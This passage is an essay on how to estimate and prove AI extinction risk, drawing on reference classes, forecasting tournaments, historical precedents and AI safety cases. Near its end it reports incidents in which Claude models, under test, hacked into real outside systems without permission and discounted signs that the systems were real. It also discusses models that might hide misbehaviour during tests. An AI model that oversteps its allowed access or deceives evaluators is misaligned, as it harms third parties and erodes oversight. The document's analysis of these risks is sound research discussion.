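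Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, had once recommended using the outside view much more, but in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021) he wanted people to drop the term. He had heard it applied to extrapolating trends, deferring to experts, correcting for bias and dismissing whatever sounds like science fiction. He guessed that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class, so people were giving the other methods a good reputation they hadn't earned. He didn't object to reference classes, but distinguished them from analogies, which rest on fewer cases and looser similarities. By that standard, comparisons of AI to inventions and to species are both analogies.

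On their site AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a base rate is useful only to the extent that the process behind the past cases resembles the process behind the new one. They say this resemblance is strong for coin tosses, weaker for car accidents, weaker still for political events such as a Greek exit, and weakest for extinction from AI. In their view, we can't use animal extinctions, the industrial revolution or deadly accidents to predict whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

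That is a strong objection to a precise figure, but a weaker one to the comparison with species, which concerns what might happen once such AI exists. It also applies to optimists, who can't rely on the harmless record of earlier inventions if no class of past cases fits. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves compare AI with electricity and the internet. They could reply that they use those comparisons for qualitative insight, which they allow, and not to calculate odds, but a pessimist could defend the comparison with gorillas in the same way.

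### What makes a comparison a good one

The most useful test of whether a past case is comparable is whether the causes of its outcome are also present in the new case. Humanity survived earlier inventions largely because they had no aims of their own, and because most of their accidents were local and left time to correct mistakes. AI resembles those inventions as long as people direct it and can switch it off, but it would resemble them much less if a capable system pursued goals its makers didn't intend.

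Large animals died out because people hunted them, burned their habitats and brought in other species, and because they bred too slowly to replace their losses. An AI system wouldn't hunt for food, but Freitas-Groff argues that the more general cause was people expanding into new places and using what they found there with little regard for their neighbours, and that AI might do the same. However, those animals had no control over what humans were like, whereas developers choose how to train an AI system, can test it first and can decide not to release it. Freitas-Groff accepts that this may make the species figures too high, though he leans slightly towards thinking them too low.

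Looking for shared causes also brings up cases that neither side usually mentions. AI developers train capable agents to serve them, and people have done that before. Sheepdogs have never taken control from farmers, but the Mamluks, slave soldiers whom Egypt's sultans had trained from boyhood, killed the sultan in 1250 and ruled the country for more than 250 years.

A forecaster should also choose the class before knowing what it implies. People who choose the inventions or the species already know that humanity survived and the mammoths didn't. To avoid this, a forecaster can write down a rule for membership and let someone with no stake in the answer find the cases. Even a rule applied honestly leaves room for judgement, and Freitas-Groff's count of threatening inventions ranged from 7 to 81. A rule for species, such as "an animal much cleverer than its neighbours arrives", would include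 many apes that did little harm, and it would stop people from choosing only humans because they know what happened to the mammoths.

When several classes pass these tests about equally well, it makes sense to combine them. Suppose AI will turn out to be either a tool like earlier inventions, with a 0.6% chance of causing extinction, or a dominant newcomer like early humans, with a 50% chance. If we give the newcomer case a probability of 20%, the overall risk of extinction is about 10.5%. The overall risk passes the 2% threshold for testing once the probability of the newcomer case reaches about 3%, and the 12.5% threshold for a ban once it reaches about 24%.

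Halving or doubling the 0.6% for inventions would not change the result of this calculation much. The result depends almost entirely on how likely AI is to become a dominant newcomer, and neither list contains that probability. Experiments on how AI systems behave unsupervised can supply some of the evidence, and forecasters have to use their judgment for the rest.

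## What forecasting tournaments show about optimists and pessimists

When a forecast rests largely on judgement, we can ask how well the forecaster has judged other things. Nobody can check today whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, but people who estimate that risk can also predict events in the next three years, and those predictions can be checked. If people who expect disaster were consistently better or worse at short-term predictions than people who don't, we would have a reason to prefer one group's priors to the other's.

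### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to improve predictions, collected both kinds of forecast from June to October 2022 in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which Philip Tetlock helped to organise. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes how 80 superforecasters and 89 experts went through four stages of forecasting and discussion. The organisers rewarded participants for accurate forecasts and for written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate. The 172 questions covered AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, over periods from a few years to the rest of the century.

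The organisers couldn't wait until 2100 to pay out, and nobody could collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction, so for distant questions they rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts. This had worked as well as ordinary scoring in some earlier tests, such as forecasts of the effects of Covid-19 policies. Narayanan and Kapoor, writing on AI as Normal Technology, doubt that this method works for extinction from AI, because evidence is so scarce that extra effort may not make forecasts more accurate. In a later tournament, participants could also start from the medians the institute has already published.

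In this tournament, the median probability given for human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. A quarter of the experts gave 0.25% or less and another quarter gave 12% or more, so the spread among experts was wider than the gap between the two groups' medians.

Few participants changed their minds after four months of argument. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, call this puzzling if the participants were carefully updating on evidence. They find it less puzzling if participants were looking to confirm what they already believed, and did so more freely when no result would embarrass them soon. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, which fits that explanation but also fits a sincere belief that AI will become dangerous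 only once it is far more capable. These participants also expected other people's long-run forecasts to be higher than they were. That is harder to explain by such a belief, though people often overestimate how many others agree with them.

### Why the two sides stayed apart

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were sceptical about the risk from AI and 11 who were concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were all experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and by others in effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good. Over eight weeks the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

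The two groups debated whether AI would cause extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100. The concerned group's median probability fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Little of even this small change came from the debate. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain why they still disagreed.

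Participants also looked for questions that would have answers by 2030 and might change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find a system that could copy itself and avoid being shut down. On average, they expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The institute points out that any one question is unlikely to do much more, because people who expected a single answer to settle most of their dispute would already disagree less.

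The two groups also differed on what evidence would change their minds. Sceptics would respond most to new lethal technologies or to AI systems seeking power in harmful ways, while the concerned group cared more about progress in making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Neither group expected AI's near-term economic effects or most gains in its abilities to change their estimates much.

The sceptics and the concerned participants agreed on more than their headline figures suggest. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance and the concerned group a 40% chance that AI would cause extinction, a huge fall in population or widespread misery. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans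 as the main force in the world by 2045, and the sceptics expected this in 2450.

Much of the disagreement came from the choice of past cases. The sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the large mammals that died out when humans arrived. Sceptics also distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. Some of them still thought a 1% risk was far too high, and one saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance of losing most of humanity.

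In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) reached a similar conclusion without bringing the two sides together. They used several language models to extract the reasoning from interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast, including 209 conclusions about existential risk, and had two people check a sample. Optimists and pessimists rarely disagreed about current facts or values. The computer scientists Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both considered extinction unacceptable and agreed about what AI can do now. They disagreed about how quickly it would improve and whether people could recover from a failure.

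Podcast guests aren't a representative sample, and what they say in an interview may not be what convinced them. But if the main disagreement is about forecasts and causes, evidence should be able to settle some of it.

### How the short-range forecasts turned out

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025. Both groups had underestimated AI. The table gives the probabilities they had assigned to what actually happened on three standard tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025:

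| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions in many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the mathematical olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If we treat each group as a single forecaster, the olympiad result was 3.7 times more probable on the experts' view than on the superforecasters'. The four outcomes weren't independent, because a general acceleration in AI would have produced all of them. The ratio for all four together is therefore probably much nearer to the ratio for one outcome, which is between 2 and 4, than to the product of the four ratios. That product is about 65, which would be strong evidence that the experts understood AI progress better.

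Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about green technology. Part of the AI experts' advantage may therefore be that their field was the one that advanced quickly.

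Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts did about equally well. Both easily beat a sample of the educated public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple formulas, one assuming no change and the other assuming that current trends would continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but not enough to beat the trend formula. The formulas had some advantage because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen.

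The correlations between people's accuracy on these questions and their views on long-run risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. There were only 38 questions, few of them about AI, so a modest relationship could easily have gone unnoticed.

### Misjudging capability and misjudging danger

The follow-up study suggests that expecting faster AI progress would make little difference to the superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk, although a pessimist might argue that they gave those estimates because they expected slow progress, and should raise them now that AI has improved quickly. The sceptics already gave powerful AI a 90% chance of arriving by 2100. If they became certain that it would arrive and changed nothing else, their estimate of catastrophe would rise from 0.12% to about 0.13%. Their estimate was low because they thought that even powerful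 AI would have less than a 1 in 700 chance of causing a catastrophe this century.

Rapid progress may itself be dangerous, though. The Forecasting Research Institute has regularly surveyed AI experts, superforecasters and the public since 2025 through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity by 2100 at 2% if progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Forecasters explained that rapid progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. If we ignore intermediate rates of progress, an expert who accepts both figures and raises their estimate of the chance of rapid progress from 20% to 60% should raise their estimate of the overall risk from 3.6% to 6.8%. For that expert, evidence that AI capabilities will advance rapidly is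 also evidence of greater danger, although the 2% and 10% are untested judgements.

The same panel expects rapid AI progress to bring large benefits, including a ten-year rise in life expectancy, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. Faster progress could therefore increase both the risk and how much people would lose by stopping.

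The superforecasters' general reputation gives optimists little support. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2024 that if we trusted anyone's estimates of extinction risk, we should trust those of forecasting experts, because specialists had done worse in earlier research. But in this tournament, specialists did about as well as superforecasters overall and better on AI. The superforecasters had also earned their reputation largely on political and economic questions, where assuming that little will change often works. That assumption would make their forecasts worse if AI turned out to be an exception.

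### Exaggerated risks that go unnoticed

A forecaster can have an excellent record and still tend to exaggerate rare dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this with two imaginary forecasters who answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0% to 100%. One always gives the true probability. The other does the same but never goes below 1%, even for an event with a one-in-a-million chance. The second forecaster gives the wrong probability on only about 1 question in 100, and each error barely affects the score, so luck on the other questions hides the difference. Each would have to answer on the order of a hundred million questions for the first to have a 95% chance of the better score under the logarithmic rule, which scores people by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. Under the Brier score, which uses squared errors, each would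 have to answer about a trillion.

These numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, their scores would be identical whenever the true probability was above 1%, so luck on those questions would cancel out. About 100,000 questions would then be enough under the logarithmic rule, or about 1,000 if every event had a probability below 1%. Detecting large exaggerations takes even fewer questions. If someone gives each of 300 independent events a 1% chance and none happens, that is already evidence against the forecasts by the rule of three.

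So a tournament could detect people who exaggerate rare risks in general. But it can't provide 300 independent questions that resemble extinction from AI, and people who forecast rare earthquakes or sudden resignations well may not forecast that risk well. This objection is narrower than Narayanan and Kapoor's, but it still means that no one can use a track record to certify an estimate of 3% or 0.38%.

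The logarithmic rule severely penalizes giving a low probability to an event that then happens. A forecaster who gave it 1% loses 4.6 points, one who gave it one in a million loses 13.8, and one who gave it zero loses infinitely many, which no later success can make up. A forecaster who gives 1% to an event that doesn't happen loses only 0.01 points. Narayanan and Kapoor infer that a forecaster who is unsure of the true probability should report the higher end of the range.

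The logarithmic rule does not reward forecasters for exaggerating a risk. If you think the true risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1%, your best answer under the rule is the average, about 0.5%, which is also the right number for weighing expected losses. That is about 50 times the low figure and only half the high one because the high figure contributes more to the average.

Narayanan and Kapoor have a better argument, which is that the people who make these forecasts may share a bias towards high estimates. People often go into AI research because they believe AI will change the world, and many forecasters belong to communities that worry about extinction. In most subjects, experience would eventually expose such a bias, but nobody gets repeated feedback about extinction. A bias towards low estimates would be just as hard to detect, though, until a catastrophe exposed it.

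### Forecasts of AI since 2025

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, checked 421 people's AI predictions for 2025. Most were worried about AI, and three-quarters of them gave advanced AI more than a 10% chance of leading to something as bad as extinction. Their median forecasts for two hard tests, one of mathematics and one of machine-learning research, were almost exactly right. They somewhat overestimated AI's score on a programming test and underestimated its score on a computer-security test, where it scored 82% rather than the 62% they expected. They expected three leading AI companies to be earning $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but the figure was $30.4 billion.

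These results show that people who worry about extinction can make sensible forecasts about AI, but the survey had no comparable group of optimists. Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. As a group, respondents gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk that its models could help people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and OpenAI did raise it. Forecasting that rating is closer to forecasting danger than forecasting a test score is, though the rating concerns what a model could help someone do rather than harm that anyone has done. Respondents expected about 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

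Some of the expert panel's forecasts soon went out of date. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. METR measured a model at 3.1 hours in May, three days before the survey closed. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that in the summer of 2026 leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one that year, and cites this as an example of how top forecasters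 underestimate AI every year.

By the spring of 2026, superforecasters expected AI to become about as capable as experts did. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey that spring, both groups gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median superforecaster expects it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050. Over nine months, superforecasters had also raised their estimate of AI's impact on society by about twice as much as experts had. In the next survey, superforecasters gave a 70% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, while experts gave 62%. Such an event is very far from extinction, but superforecasters can no longer be described as expecting little from AI.

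Some pessimists have overestimated how fast AI would progress. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI reaches superintelligence within a few years. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace they had predicted, a figure they later revised to about 75%. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used OpenAI's and Google's internal data to argue that the real research tasks AI can complete are less than a hundredth as long as the scenario had predicted. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored a wider set of forecasts over 18 months and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, experts had underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies had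 slightly overestimated it. Forecasts of AI progress therefore don't consistently err in one direction.

Alexander reports that specialised AI forecasters now match or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions, but that they too have underestimated AI progress, and that researchers don't yet know how much of their skill carries over to unusual questions. Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters, had raised a related concern earlier in the year. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) noted that a leading test of AI forecasters relied heavily on short-range questions with plenty of data, such as weather and sports.

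People who have forecast AI's abilities well may be worse at forecasting how governments and companies will respond, which partly determines whether a capable system causes a catastrophe. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) reviewed a forecast Kokotajlo made years earlier and found that its technical predictions mostly held up, while those about politics and culture mostly didn't.

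More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. If he has said so, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1. If he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1. Either result will be evidence about when AGI arrives rather than whether people survive it.

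## Whether safety or danger can be shown before the event

Forecasts won't settle the dispute over AI before somebody has to act, so each side will need another kind of evidence. Nobody can yet prove that AI is safe or that it is dangerous. Akash Wasil's rule, which requires proof of safety, would therefore act as a ban for now, while Max More's, which requires proof of danger, would let developers proceed.

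Scientists have faced such demands before. They met one with a calculation and another with experiments, and they have not yet met a third.

### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist helping to plan the first atomic bomb, suggested that a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes Arthur Compton's response that it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind".

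The bomb might heat the surrounding air until nitrogen nuclei fused. The energy released might then heat the next layer of air, and so on around the planet. But hot air also loses energy as its electrons give off radiation, most of which escapes. If the losses exceed the gains at every temperature, the reaction dies out. In a 1946 report, three of the project's physicists calculated the ratio of losses to gains, which they called the safety factor. It fell as the air got hotter, to about 1.6 at more than 100 billion degrees, which is thousands of times hotter than the centre of the Sun.

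The factor of 1.6 was a deliberately cautious estimate of the safety margin, because the physicists had exaggerated the danger wherever they were unsure. Nobody had measured how readily two nitrogen nuclei react, so the physicists assumed a reaction at every collision. That gave them a figure about 16 times the highest measured for neutrons hitting nitrogen. They still asked for more work, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental data behind it. The report came out a year after the first test, so it is unclear how much of the argument they had when they fired the bomb. A fuller calculation in 1979 found that neither the air nor the oceans could burn in this way. Igniting the oceans would require adding about 20 times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as they contain and setting off a bomb of 20 million megatons.

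The builders had to satisfy only themselves, and the public didn't know there was a question. But the builders could meet the burden of proof, because the fear concerned one mechanism in a familiar substance, and an upper limit on the energy gains was enough to answer it. The argument covered every temperature, so the atmosphere was in no danger even when designers badly underestimated the power of a hydrogen bomb in 1954.

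### Recombinant DNA

Biologists had no such calculation in the early 1970s, when they learned to join DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a common gut bacterium. He postponed the experiment after colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped and colonised people. In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on experiments that would give bacteria new toxins, new antibiotic resistance or DNA from animal viruses. They acknowledged that nobody had demonstrated the risks of these experiments.

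The moratorium lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and replaced it with precautions that increased with the estimated risk. Experiments that seemed harmless could go ahead with ordinary precautions. Riskier ones needed special laboratories and weakened bacteria that would die outside them, and a few remained off limits. Researchers had to show that their precautions matched a rough estimate of the danger, but not that recombinant DNA was safe in general. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned this approach into detailed guidelines.

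Researchers then tested some of the fears. In a maximum-containment laboratory, government scientists put the genome of polyoma, a virus that easily infects mice, into bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice. Live bacteria carrying a single copy of the genome did not infect the mice with the virus. Other researchers found that the standard laboratory strain survived poorly in the human gut, and that many animal genes come in pieces that bacteria can't put together. The authorities began to relax the rules in 1979, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed only basic precautions.

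The precautions made some research harder. In 1978 the Harvard biologist Walter Gilbert took a team to a British military laboratory because its work on the human insulin gene required the highest level of containment. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to think the whole exercise had been a mistake. Since the experiments turned out to be harmless, we can't tell whether the system would have caught a dangerous one. But the episode shows that a temporary burden on builders can produce evidence and then be lifted, at least when researchers can test the danger on a small scale and an accident would probably begin in a single laboratory.

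### Mirror bacteria

Many of life's molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like gloves, and living things use almost entirely one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including several who had worked towards making mirror life, warned in the journal *Science* that such an organism might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants, as well as the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check. They thought nobody should make one without compelling evidence that it would not be extraordinarily dangerous.

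The burden of proof falls on the builder here, as in the strong precautionary principle, and would be very hard to meet. The obvious test would be to make a mirror bacterium and see what happens, which is what the scientists want to prevent. Researchers can study how immune cells respond to single mirror molecules, which can't reproduce. A strong response would be some evidence of safety, but it would not show how a whole organism would behave in a forest or an ocean. Some biologists doubt that a mirror bacterium could find enough food in the wild, but nobody can check that safely either.

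Even so, the proposal met little resistance. Nobody was close to making a mirror bacterium, no industry depended on one, and chemists could go on developing mirror molecules as medicines. In 2025 a UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium, and scientists met in Paris and Manchester to discuss which research should stop. They disagreed about how close to a living mirror cell research should be allowed to get, since much of the work on parts of a mirror cell is useful in its own right. In 2026 there is still no treaty, and the restraint depends mainly on agreement among scientists and funders.

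| | Who had to show what | Standard | What settled it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Igniting the atmosphere | The bomb's designers, that the air would not burn | Their own, possibly three in a million | A calculation that exaggerated the danger |
| Recombinant DNA | Experimenters, that their precautions matched the risk | A rough estimate by experts | Experiments under containment |
| Mirror bacteria | Anyone who wants to make one, that it would be safe | "Compelling evidence" | Nothing so far |

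AI fits none of these cases well. Developers can test less capable systems first, as the biologists did, but people fear that a more capable system will behave differently. AI also has no single mechanism to rule out, unlike the burning of the air. And AI developers have customers and enormous investments, which nobody had in mirror bacteria, so imposing a burden of proof they can't meet would be far more expensive.

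### What a safety case contains

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It lets a builder meet the burden of proof without claiming certainty. British regulators first required one for nuclear power in 1965, and other dangerous industries followed. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A developer might claim that a model can't give serious help to someone making a biological weapon. The argument would be that such a person needs to complete certain tasks, that the model fails at them, and that the testers tried hard enough to draw out its full ability. The evidence would include test results and expert judgements. If the testers gave up too early, the claim has no support, even if the model failed many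 tests.

This argument from inability no longer holds once a model is capable enough to do harm. The developer must then argue that safeguards would prevent the harm, or that the model wouldn't try to cause it. Both claims are harder to support, because the developer has to predict how the model and its users will behave.

Lee and colleagues explain why methods from aviation don't transfer easily to AI. Engineers design an aircraft to a specification, know most of the ways its parts can fail, and can expect the same input to produce the same output. Developers train an AI model towards a simple goal, such as predicting the next word, and discover afterwards what it can do. Its behaviour may change with the wording of a request. A company that builds a product on someone else's model may not know when the supplier has changed it. Developers therefore often argue that a system is no worse than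 whatever it replaces, although nobody may have shown that the old system was safe.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, think AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" but left out much of the method. In their view, most AI safety cases begin when the model is finished, and amount to saying that the developer looked for problems and didn't find any. An aircraft is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, and test flights are only one part of the argument for its safety. Feakins, Habli and Morgan want AI developers to identify hazards before training, choose data and methods that reduce them, and keep revising the safety case until the system goes out of use. Otherwise it can become "paper safety", a document used to approve what the company was going to do anyway.

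Starting earlier is good advice, and some of it is easy to follow. For example, a developer can decide before training to leave out material about dangerous weapons. Starting earlier also produces more evidence, but it doesn't supply the missing theory. An aircraft engineer can explain why a thicker bolt makes a wing safer, but an AI developer often can't explain why a change in training would prevent deception.

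In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) is more doubtful about how much a safety case can establish. A general-purpose system can receive an effectively unlimited range of inputs, so no finite set of tests can show that it is safe for all of them. This goes beyond the problem of testing for very low failure rates, because there is no fixed set of situations to sample from. Navaie also warns that passing a test may itself be evidence of deception. There is some truth in this, although it resembles Earl Warren's reasoning about the absence of sabotage. Suppose that out of 100 models, 70 are safe, 20 would misbehave openly and 10 would misbehave but hide it during tests. A test that catches the 20 leaves 80 models, 10 of them deceptive. The chance that a model is deceptive is therefore 12.5% after it passes, up from 10%, but the chance that it is dangerous at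 all has fallen from 30% to 12.5%. The test is still worth running, though repeating it would never reduce the remaining 12.5%.

Independent checking might help, since outsiders can look for deception in other ways. Navaie examined ten papers on AI safety and found that none cited an independent check of its central claim. With so small a sample, the true share of papers that cite one could be as high as about 28%, and only one person classified the papers. Navaie therefore proposes standards that would make safety claims easy to inspect and dispute, without certifying that any system is safe. This aim is realistic. A regulator could use a good safety case to find exactly which assumption to attack, and the case could support a narrow claim about a particular model for a limited time. No one can yet write a convincing safety case for a system much more capable than its makers.

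### When a developer cannot rule danger out

Anthropic used a different rule when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The company had promised stronger protections for any model that could substantially help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but it added the protections because it could not rule this out, as it had been able to do for earlier models. They included filters against dangerous requests and better security against theft of the model.

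This rule puts the burden of proof on the builder, but a builder that fails to meet it loses much less than it would under a ban, since Anthropic could still sell the model. In the formula for precautions, a small loss gives a low threshold for acting, so it made sense to act on a danger that might well not exist. The rule also let the company protect the public without waiting for studies of whether the model really helps amateurs, which can take months.

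The rule requires a developer to stop if it can't rule out the danger and the next level of protection doesn't exist yet. Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to pausing in that situation, but in February 2026 the company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. It reasoned that if one careful company stopped while others continued, the less careful ones would set the pace of development. This could be true, but every competitor can make the same argument, and a promise to pause has little value if a company can withdraw it when pausing would put it behind its competitors.

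In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), still considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable, but says the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The company's earlier commitment required it to have adequate protections before it continued. The new one places the burden of proof on those who think safety is impossible, and the company itself judges whether they have met it.

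Amodei has accepted some smaller delays. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model before using it for research on improving later ones. It also postponed training its next model from November to January to work on security and alignment. These steps are evidence that a company can slow down voluntarily, at least for weeks.

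### The evidence dilemma

A government that acts on early and limited evidence of AI risks may adopt measures that turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but if it waits for conclusive evidence, a sudden advance may leave it no time to prepare. The *International AI Safety Report*, which Yoshua Bengio chairs and about 100 experts write with the backing of some 30 countries, calls this the "evidence dilemma".

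The dilemma is harder than an ordinary choice under uncertainty because AI changes while people study it. By the time researchers understand one model, companies are selling its successor. OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on research tasks in seven months. Many laws take longer than that to pass, which adds to the delay in collecting evidence.

In 2025 Anthropic, Amodei's company, supported laws that required companies to disclose their risks and precautions, but not to pass any test. In June 2026 Amodei wrote that "the risks are clearly here" and called for binding rules like those for aircraft. In September he called for a slower pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). At the start of December, VandeHei and Allen (2026) noted in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that eleven weeks had passed since then without a new law. Someone who waits for clear evidence should therefore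 also count the months it then takes to get an enforceable rule.

One way to reduce the dilemma is to agree on a response beforehand. A government might pass a law now that requires stronger protections if tests show a certain ability. People who disagree about whether the ability will ever appear can still agree on the law, because those who doubt it will appear expect the requirement never to take effect. A government can also require companies to produce evidence before release, as European chemical law does. Neither approach helps if the first clear sign of danger is the disaster itself, or if people can't agree on what the sign would be.

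### What would count as proof of danger

To prove that an AI system will cause a catastrophe, a critic would have to show that it can, that it will act in a way that leads to one, and that people will fail to stop it. Testers can measure a system's abilities fairly well and observe how it acts in tests and in ordinary use, though it may act differently when it has more power. But no one can fully observe people failing to stop a system until it happens, so complete proof would come only with the catastrophe. Critics can reasonably offer only partial evidence in advance, and people who doubt them should say how much of it would change their minds.

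Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) provides partial evidence. It covers four cases in which Claude models gained access to other organisations' real computer systems without permission during tests of the models' hacking skills. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. The models were also running without the safeguards Anthropic puts on released versions, which is normal in such tests.

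On the reassuring reading, people made a mistake and the models did what their testers had asked. Someone who believes a building is a film set may break down a door without being a burglar. The company also searched about 481 million records of its models' activity and found no other case as serious, and no attempt by the models to hide what they had done in these four cases.

The alarming reading is that the models should have stopped. Anthropic itself judged that they had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the first three incidents and a separate one to a failure of operational security and to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. In the separate case, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had deliberately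 given a model internet access, so a faulty connection can't explain the unauthorised actions the model went on to take.

The two readings are compatible, and the incidents are modest evidence for the larger fear. Suppose the chance of seeing such incidents within a year is 90% if AI models are disposed to put their tasks above other people's interests, and 50% if they are basically well behaved but sometimes confused. The likelihood ratio is then 1.8, so someone who gave the first possibility a 5% chance should move to about 9%, and someone who gave it 50% should move to about 64%. If the models had plainly known that the systems were real and had hidden what they did, the ratio might be 20, which would move the first person from 5% to 51%. These figures are invented, but they show how much the conclusion depends on what the models believed and whether they concealed anything.

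The 481 million records are less reassuring than they seem, because in most of them the model had no opportunity to break into anything. A useful failure rate would divide the four failures by only the number of occasions when a model had access to real systems and some sign that they were real. There must be far fewer of those occasions, and four failures might be a large share of them.

Blaming the incidents on people and their equipment is reassuring about the model, but it also gives us less reason to rely on those people and that equipment to control a model that really is trying to cause harm. A company that argues it could contain a dangerous model has to know what the model is connected to. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 records, missed the fourth incident, which happened in January 2026. The company found it only in August, while collecting records for outside reviewers.

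### Who must show what in 2026

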